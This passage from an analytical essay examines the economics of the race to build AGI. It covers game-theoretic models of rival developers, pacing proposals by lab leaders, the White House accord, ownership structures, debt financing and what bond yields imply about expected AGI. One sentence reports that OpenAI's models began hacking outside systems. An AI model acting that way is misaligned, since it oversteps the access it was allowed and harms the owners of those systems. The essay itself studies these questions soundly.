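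AI has since become an industry of several competing developers, as Hanson expected. This does little to weaken Miller's argument, because with more rivals it is more likely that another will continue if one developer stops. The speed of the change matters more, because if the danger grew over months, investors could sell their shares and governments could intervene while money still had value.

It is hard to tell whether investors reason as Miller predicted. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus included both a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and a warning of existential risk. But investors who believed the warning but ignored it because they couldn't escape the danger would pay about the same for the shares as investors who didn't believe the warning.

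### When rivals share the same loss

A company with a determined rival can be in the same position as Miller's small investor. In Tan's model, two rivals are close to building AGI, and each can either deploy it first or let the other do so. The winner takes the whole prize, but a disaster hurts both equally. If V is the prize, C is the cost of deployment, q is the chance of disaster and D is the loss that each would suffer, the payoffs are

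going first: (1 − q) × V − q × D − C

going second: −q × D

A company faces the same expected loss from a disaster, q × D, whether it goes first or second, so the loss cancels when it compares the two. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 500. Going first is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30, and going second is worth −100. Each company would rather go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth 0. If the disaster would cost each of them 5,000, going first is worth −930 and going second −1,000, so the advantage of going first is still 70.

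Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which companies deploy even though they expect a net loss. In the example, a company does better by going first than second once the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 137.5. If the loss from a disaster rises to 5,000, that upper limit rises to 1,262.5. A worse disaster therefore makes the race irrational over a wider range of prizes without making it less likely.

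Only the size of the disaster cancels out. A higher chance of disaster does put companies off, because a company can't collect the prize after a disaster. But in the example, the chance would have to reach 90% before neither company wanted to go first.

The incentive is stronger if a company thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 15% if it deploys first and 20% if its rival does. Going first is now worth 0 and going second is still worth −100. The company would go first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it would lose 85 on average instead of 100. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Each of them can believe his company is the most careful, though at most one can be right. The premium also grows with the size of the disaster, so the people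 who fear AGI most may have the strongest incentive to deploy it first.

### What changes if holding back lowers the risk

The payoff of −100 for going second assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Suppose instead there is a chance h that the rival will hold back if the company does. Waiting is then worth −(1 − h) × q × D, which is better than going first if

h > [(1 − q) × V − C] ÷ (q × D)

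| Loss to each company | Going first | Going second | Chance of the rival holding back that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +10 | −60 | no chance is high enough |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | above 70% |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | above 7% |

A larger disaster now gives a company much more reason to wait. If each company would lose 5,000 in a disaster, a company should wait even if its rival will probably go ahead. Waiting can also be the better choice when the rival is certain to deploy, if the delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. With a loss of 500, the chance of disaster would have to fall from 20% to below 6% to justify waiting, but with a loss of 5,000 it would only have to fall below 18.6%.

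The table also shows when companies could restrain each other. If going first has a negative value, a company that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too. This is true throughout Tan's suicide region, so the same payoffs can lead to a ruinous race or a lasting truce. Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the decision before a race begins, and that once it is under way each side should assume the other will accelerate. Tan may be right, but the algebra can't establish what rivals expect of each other.

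Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But an accident could slow it if it convinced each company that the others were likely to stop.

One remedy Tan proposes is a liability that falls only on the company that deploys, which doesn't cancel out because the rival doesn't face it. Setting it at twice the loss that each company would suffer, or 1,000 in the example, makes the leader take account of its rival's loss as well as its own. Nobody could collect after a true catastrophe, so the company would have to put up the money in advance and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. The required deposit may also be smaller than the formula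 suggests. Under the formula, the company pays only if there is a disaster, so if the chance of disaster is 20%, a deposit that it was certain to forfeit could be a fifth as large.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received a quarter of it, each company would still prefer to go first, but by 30 instead of 70. The follower would need about 48% to remove the incentive to go first wherever deployment would harm the two companies overall, and the required share gets closer to half as the danger grows. Competition between companies may already divide the prize to some extent. Tan's players are "sovereign agents", and a country that loses the race loses nearly everything, but an AI company that comes second can often catch up, so it has less need to deploy first.

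### Choosing between speed and safety

Developers also have to decide how careful to be while building the system. In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between developers who could sacrifice safety for speed. According to Gan's summary of their work, the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the risk of catastrophe. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed, and the danger rises. Beyond a critical market size, the companies keep racing even though each would lose on average if any of them achieved AGI.

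Suppose, for example, that the prize is again worth 100, a disaster costs every company 500, and research costs nothing. With two companies, the chance of disaster is 5%. Each has an equal chance of the prize, so pursuing AGI is worth 47.5 − 25, or 22.5, to each. With four companies, each in more of a hurry, the chance of disaster is 10%, and pursuing AGI is worth 22.5 − 50, or −27.5. If one of the four dropped out and the chance of disaster fell to 8%, that company would still lose 40 on average because it would have no chance of the prize, so it does better to stay in and lose 27.5.

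More resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few companies, extra resources can improve safety because each company can devote more to it. Limiting developers' access to compute could then reduce safety. A company in the model can also slow the race somewhat on its own if it convincingly commits to being slower and safer, because its rivals should then slow down too.

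In Gan's model, three racing companies reach superhuman AI scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. If they all followed a common rule on how much compute to put into research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The difference comes from what each company wants in return for a month's delay. A month gives safety research more time, which reduces the total hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period). Acting together, the companies should accept another month if it reduces the hazard by at least r, their monthly discount rate. A racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least

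N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

where N is the number of companies, k measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and w is the part of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. The first term is N times r because each company counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed creates. The second is the advantage over rivals that it would give up by waiting. Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a k of 0.075 and a w of one half. A racing company then demands a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times what would satisfy the companies together.

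Racing is bad for shareholders in this model too. By Gan's formulas, the common rule would more than triple the companies' combined expected value, even after allowing for the longer wait.

These numbers describe a scenario, and nobody has measured the most important inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted k, the strength of the contest, to an assumed research share of 50%. The companies in the model discount future profits at only 3% a year, so a delay barely reduces the value of those profits. The model also leaves out the benefit to customers of getting better products sooner. Under the common rule, research takes 0.06% of compute, which is close to a halt.

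The results are less dramatic if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Competition for the prize then explains 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the main scenario, and most of the rest comes from companies ignoring the harm to their rivals. The 44% and 65% are averages, because each share depends on which cause Gan removes first. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces the assumed speed, because companies would put at least half their compute into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these aren't for a race at full speed.

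In this model, companies would also have reason to slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their findings immediately, because each company's research would speed up all of them equally and nobody could get ahead. The effect would be much weaker in practice, because open releases come late and leave a lot out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### When danger can make companies stop

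Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh support a more hopeful conclusion, because the companies in them can see and respond to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

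Suppose that two companies' profits each grow by 10% a year if both race, and that safety research advances half as fast as they do when racing. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by only 5% a year, but there is no danger. Both are better off slowing down if racing would bring a disaster risk of more than 5% a year. Even then, they may not both stay slow, because a company that sped up alone would gain at its rival's expense and grow even faster than 10%.

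The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

| Risk of disaster | What companies can be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Low | Race |
| Intermediate | Either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| High | Pace themselves; racing forever is no longer in their interest |

High risk has this effect because a company that pauses can rely partly on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's result doesn't require the companies to be public-spirited, since it counts only the loss of their own future profits. If the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. The result doesn't mean that high risk makes companies safe, because they could still race for a while before slowing down.

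Tan reaches the opposite conclusion largely because Tan's model ends with a single deployment, and the rival can't respond to it. That model is the better guide if one company could suddenly gain a decisive lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is more realistic if companies improve their systems gradually and can see each other's progress. But developers often have stronger systems than they release to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes pacing harder. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

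An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies companies that can stop developing but can't start again. In its model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so companies that stop can safely keep earning money from what they have built. A company should continue as long as another year of progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster.

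For example, suppose a year of progress raises profits by 10% through better products and another 20% by taking business from an equally advanced rival. The risk of disaster starts at 2% a year and doubles annually. If the companies can observe each other perfectly, neither will continue past a risk of 30%, which is reached after about 3.9 years. Without the business taken from the rival, they would stop at 10%, after about 2.3 years. Competition therefore lets the risk get three times as high. If the risk had started at 4%, both dates would come a year earlier, so a higher initial risk does stop the companies sooner.

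Slow news can undo this, because if a company takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, the rival gains nothing by stopping first, and both may carry on until disaster is certain. Distrust can have the same effect if each company thinks the other is too likely never to stop. But when the companies trust each other moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

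### How the companies have behaved

Chief executives have described being in much the same position as the developers in these models. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed but, according to Fudenberg and Koh, doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

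The following month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while its competitors pressed ahead.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reaching such an agreement as an extremely complex process of arms control. Nolan noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares only a week earlier, and that some observers suspected hype.

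Kaplan's reason for not stopping alone is too strong even for Gan's model, in which competition is fierce. If one of the model's three companies nearly halts its research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. But by Gan's formulas, the company's own expected value would fall by about a fifth, while its rivals' would roughly double. Stopping alone would help people, but a company would have difficulty defending it to shareholders.

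By September Amodei was asking for more than an emergency pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, and that commercial incentives could make the dangers worse. Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

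In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race. A leader could profit from an agreement that froze companies' relative positions. But Anthropic's interest in the proposal isn't a reason to reject it. UChicago Harris points out that companies may want common rules because they would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A plan's terms would be better evidence of its purpose. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader may have to wait for it. If Anthropic proposed terms like that, it would risk its own lead.

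The companies have signed a much weaker agreement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure that those controls work, use an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. It has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

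Relying on internal controls looked risky even on the day OpenAI presented its new products. Basu notes that the New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. It might still lead companies to devote more compute to safety. If all three raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop is limited because the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the same share for safety, a common rule on research would lower the chance to 4%.

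The outside audits could do more good if they let companies check on each other, since hidden progress is one of the main obstacles to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so a company that wanted to slow down would still have to guess how advanced its rivals' unreleased systems were.

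## What investors, lenders and controlling owners reward

How fast a developer moves also depends on who pays for its chips and who can replace its directors. Shareholders can vote out the board or refuse to buy new shares. Lenders can refuse to renew a loan, and a cloud company can decline to build the next data centre. A founder with most of the votes can ignore unhappy shareholders but can't force anyone to lend.

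### Private, listed and founder-controlled developers

Robin Hanson's reply to Miller suggests that ownership affects which investments a company makes. Hanson argued that listed companies mostly make investments that poorly informed stock traders can be reasonably confident will earn a good return, and leave subtler opportunities to private companies. He cited figures showing that private companies made 54.5% of American business investment in 2007, that they were 3.5 times as responsive as listed companies to changes in their investment opportunities, and that a controlling shareholder managed 83.2% of them.

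| Company | Ownership | Who controls it | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors | Pursuing AGI |
| Anthropic | Private, preparing to list | Its founders and a trust | Pursuing self-improving AI |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Pursuing AGI |
| Google | Listed | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Pursuing AGI |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg | Pursuing superintelligence |
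| Microsoft, Amazon | Listed | No single shareholder | Funding developers and building their own models |
| Apple, IBM | Listed | No single shareholder | Holding back |

Whether a company has someone in control seems to matter more than whether it is private. The five developers with the most compute all have someone in control, including the two that are publicly listed, while Apple and IBM, which have held back, do not.

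Microsoft and Amazon fit Hanson's argument less well. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) gives expected capital expenditure for 2026 of $175 billion at Microsoft and about $220 billion at Amazon. Much of that pays for data centres they can rent to customers, which is the kind of investment Hanson thought ordinary shareholders would accept. But both companies also develop their own models, and Microsoft has a superintelligence team. The sample is also very small, and founders may control the companies in it mainly because most of those companies are young.

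Hanson had in mind owners who risk their own money, whereas founders of listed companies often hold a far larger portion of the votes than of the shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand it, but investors have had little financial reason to refuse it.

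### From capped returns to ordinary shares

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it initially capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent.

A cap on returns discourages investors from backing long shots. Suppose a successful AGI project would return 500 times their investment. Without a cap, they would break even with a 0.2% chance of success, but with a cap of 100 times their investment they would need a 1% chance. The cap also removes their financial reason to fund superintelligence once AGI has earned them the maximum.

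OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 restructuring, when the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. That was more than the roughly $100 billion that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could reportedly have earned in total under the cap. Investors can now gain from every further increase in OpenAI's value, including any that comes from superintelligence.

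OpenAI agreed in 2019 to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This gave the two companies opposite interests, because OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft was helping to pay for research that would end its rights if it succeeded.

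They have since removed that conflict in two steps:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No longer affects the payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
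| Where OpenAI can sell | Some products only through Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud |

The October agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In April, Microsoft (2026) described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. The share was about a fifth of revenue, so stopping would have saved OpenAI around $10 billion a year at the sales rate it reported in October 2026. Reaching AGI would no longer bring OpenAI that saving, but Microsoft no longer has a financial reason to want AGI delayed.

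### What Anthropic can refuse

Anthropic has gone furthest in separating voting power from financial interest. Its stock filing describes five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A. One special share, which carries no right to profits, gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the directors.

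| Arrangement | What Anthropic can refuse | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | A more profitable plan that would harm the public | The directors can still choose the plan |
| The trust | Demands to appoint a board that puts profit first | The founders and employees can together overrule the trust |
| The founders' share | A takeover or a shareholder revolt | It lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days |
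| Non-voting shares for Amazon and Google | Their instructions as shareholders | It still needs their chips and data centres |

The trust could back a chief executive who wanted to slow down, but it doesn't have to. Its four current members include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay.

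The founders' votes will greatly exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven of them own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company. If Anthropic then lost $100 billion on a bad investment, the founders would bear about $2 billion of the loss and other owners would bear the rest. The same arrangement would let the founders give up $100 billion of profit for safety, again mostly at other people's expense.

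Formal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. The board had the legal power to refuse investors and employees, but it could have lost most of the company's staff by doing so.

Anthropic's arrangements protect it much better from its shareholders than from its suppliers, whom it must still pay. Its compute commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so slowing down could leave it with the same bills and less revenue.

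### Cloud companies as investors and suppliers

A cloud company that invests in an AI developer can earn some of its money back by selling to that developer. In April 2026 Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If a quarter of that spending were profit, Amazon would recover the full $25 billion even if its new shares became worthless. But if Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon would probably lose both the value of its shares and the rest of the promised spending.

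Microsoft depends on OpenAI in a similar way. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. OpenAI's own sales that quarter were also $10 billion, so it owed Microsoft roughly as much as its customers paid, leaving investors to cover most of its other costs.

These partners have more reason than an outside investor to keep a struggling developer going. If Microsoft let OpenAI fail, it would lose one of its largest customers and the value of its stake. Amazon's investment in Anthropic has also raised its reported profit. 陆 notes that Amazon's second-quarter net profit of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains from outside its operations, mostly on its Anthropic stake. These gains make the investment look successful, but they provide no cash for data centres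 unless Amazon sells the shares.

### The autumn sell-off

On 29 October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results. Alphabet fell 13%, Amazon 7% and Meta 6%. Two weeks earlier, South Korea's main share index had dropped 7.57% as investors worried about American inflation and whether AI spending could last.

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the four companies' AI-related capital expenditure at $207 billion for the quarter, up from $113 billion a year before. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses generated. But AI spending was only part of the reason for Alphabet's fall. Growth in its search revenue had also slowed to 12%, partly because people were reading AI summaries instead of following links, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors can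 believe that AI is very useful and still expect it to make Google less profitable.

The companies planned to spend another $232 billion in the fourth quarter. They announced the figure along with their results, so it doesn't show whether the sell-off changed their plans.

A fall in a company's share price matters mainly when the company sells new shares or pays its staff in them, because the fall doesn't reduce its cash. Alphabet, which was planning to raise $85 billion by selling shares, lost about $500 billion of market value. That increased the portion of the company it would have had to sell from about 2.2% to about 2.5%.

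The same fall is far more serious for a company that needs a lot of money relative to its value. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion needs to raise $100 billion by selling new shares. The new investors would own 17% of the company. If its value halved before the sale, they would own 29%, and some might decide not to invest.

### What lenders want

Lenders judge these projects differently because they don't share in the prize. A lender that charges interest i breaks even if the yearly chance of default is no higher than

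(i − f) ÷ (1 + i − z)

where f is the interest on a safe loan and z is the fraction of the loan that the lender recovers after a default. The riskiest part of the loan for Anthropic's Google chips pays 8.5%. If safe loans pay 4% and the lenders would recover half their money, they can accept a default risk of at most 7.7% a year. A shareholder in the AGI project from the earlier example could accept a 90% chance of failure if the developer kept a fifth of the gain.

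A developer that borrows therefore has to show that it can repay the debt from ordinary sales. Heavier borrowing should push companies towards products that already have customers, and away from research that might pay off only if it produces AGI. *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm GlobalData who similarly advised companies to secure long-term commitments from customers and put commercially viable uses of AI first.

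Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI and others, raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, compared with $5 billion from selling shares. Companies that borrow on this scale may have to refinance when demand for compute is weak or their chips are out of date.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) "risk bankruptcy" unless they can expect profits to grow in line with their spending. The five companies' capital expenditure was $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter forecast $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

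Wachter and Wachter use this spending to estimate how much the companies expect AI to raise productivity. In their model, a company's ideal stock of equipment rises in proportion to its productivity. If the companies expect at least to break even on their last dollar of spending, the build-up implies that they expect AI to multiply the sector's productivity by about 2.7. But a company that fears losing its existing business, or a founder who cares about more than profit, would spend more than their productivity forecasts alone would justify, so the estimate may be too high.

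### Who could continue from their own cash

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure. The table uses Gibson's figures, which appear to cover each company's financial year so far. That would be nine months for Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, but one quarter for Microsoft. The last column shows how much each company would have had to cut its capital expenditure to avoid using savings or outside money.

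| Company | Free cash flow | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | None |
| Meta | +$13.8 billion | None |
| Alphabet | −$4.8 billion | 4% |
| Amazon | −$61.8 billion | 35% |

The position had worsened by autumn. In the third quarter alone, Alphabet would have needed a cut of about 18%, and Meta, which was considering a $95 billion share sale, also had negative free cash flow. Still, all four companies could pay for an enormous AI programme without new investors if they built more slowly, so losing access to outside money would not force them to abandon AGI.

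Anthropic could also continue for some time. If its sales stayed at their third-quarter level, it could meet the next year's compute commitments and still have over $100 billion left. OpenAI is in a much weaker position, since its adjusted operating loss was running at about $44 billion a year. It would have to raise that much, spend its savings or cut its research. xAI depends on SpaceX's willingness to keep funding it.

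A collapse in funding would therefore probably reduce the number of developers and slow spending, but it wouldn't end the pursuit of AGI. The survivors could become more confident of winning. A fall in demand for AI is a larger danger to them, because it would reduce both their own cash and others' willingness to invest.

### What bond yields reveal about expected AGI

If investors expected AGI soon, market prices might reflect it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best place to look is long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

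In a standard simple version of this theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γ × g

where ρ measures people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and people expect 2% growth with no danger, the rate is 5%. Raising expected growth to 5% takes it to 11%, while adding a 3% yearly risk of extinction instead takes it to 8%. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises growth above 30% a year. If investors were certain of that, the formula would put the rate above 60%.

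When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

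Another possibility is that investors take AGI seriously but are very unsure how it will affect them. Uncertainty encourages people to save in case things go badly, which pushes interest rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they have ruled it out.

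*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around AI model releases. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

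To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the result was significant at the 5% level when they looked at 15 trading days on each side of a release, but not at 30. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases for which the predicted date moved earlier.

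The formula predicts the opposite if good news about AI means faster growth. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's version of the theory implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points.

Other explanations don't assume that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. One is that the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who would put much of the money into safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also suggest that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue far more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt.

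The estimated effect also depends on which models a study includes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors seem to respond to AI news, but nobody can yet infer a probability of AGI from their response.

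### Why share prices are harder to read

Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the value of the whole stock market is proportional to

1 ÷ (r − g)

With γ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 5% widens the gap between r and g from 3 to 6 percentage points, so share prices halve. With γ at 1, neither the gap nor share prices change. The direction of the stock market therefore doesn't reliably show whether investors expect AGI.

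A developer's own shares are more directly connected to AGI, but their price also includes its existing business. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. Suppose AGI would be worth another $2.5 trillion to the company. The price then implies about a 15% chance that Anthropic will gain that amount if its ordinary business is worth $600 billion, but under 3% if that business is worth $900 billion. Investors may simply expect many more companies to pay for coding agents. The price also leaves out any outcome in which money becomes worthless, as Miller pointed out.

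### Motives other than profit

Some of the people running these companies would probably pursue AGI even at an expected loss. Let B be the loss that whoever controls a company is willing to accept for other reasons. The investment condition becomes

p × s × V + R + B ≥ I

In the example where AGI costs $1 trillion and the developer keeps 5% of the gain, the developer needs a 40% chance of success to break even. If its owner would accept a loss of $200 billion, a 32% chance is enough. B is negative if the owner would give up some profit to avoid endangering other people.

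The fear that someone worse will build AGI first has been important from the beginning. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, since people would probably develop AI anyway, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Because the email was private, it is better evidence of Altman's motives than a speech to investors. Even when AGI looks unprofitable, this fear is a reason to keep pursuing it as long as a distrusted rival does.

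Curiosity and status are harder to measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods who was then working at Google, why he was doing the research. Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", the New Yorker reported in 2015. Researchers who feel this way may accept less pay to work on a risky project, or leave a company that gives up frontier work. A cautious board could then also lose the staff it needs for its ordinary products.

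The Anthropic founders' pledges are stronger evidence than a mission statement because they will cost the founders a great deal of money. If Anthropic is worth $965 billion, each founder's holding would be worth about $14 billion, and the pledge would leave each of them with less than $3 billion. The pledges weaken the case that the founders want personal wealth, but they don't show that the founders would turn down profitable work, because someone who plans to give a fortune away can still want it to be as large as possible.

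Critics have long suspected Anthropic of "doom marketing", or warning about AI to advertise how powerful its products are. A company can sincerely fear its technology and also benefit from talking about it, so the warnings alone can't show whether Anthropic is sincere. Its founders would give clearer evidence if they used their votes to give up a large, legal source of profit that a rival was ready to take.

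## Laws, taxes and liability, and profitable technologies that firms gave up

A government can make AGI a worse investment without banning it. Fines and liability add to a developer's costs, taxes take part of its profit, and expropriation could take all of it. With these included, the investment condition becomes

(1 − x) × (1 − t) × p × s × V + R ≥ I + F + L

Here x is the chance that a government seizes the profits from AGI, and t is the fraction of those profits that goes to taxes or promised donations. F is the expected cost of fines and regulation, and L is the expected cost of compensating people for harm. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that spends $1 trillion on AGI worth $50 trillion and earns nothing before building it. Each row changes one assumption and uses a discount rate of 10%.

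| Change | Chance of success needed if the developer keeps 5% | Chance needed if it keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
| Fines of $2 billion a year for ten years | 40.5% | 10.1% |
| Expected liability of $50 billion | 42% | 10.5% |
| AGI's income starts a year later | 44% | 11% |
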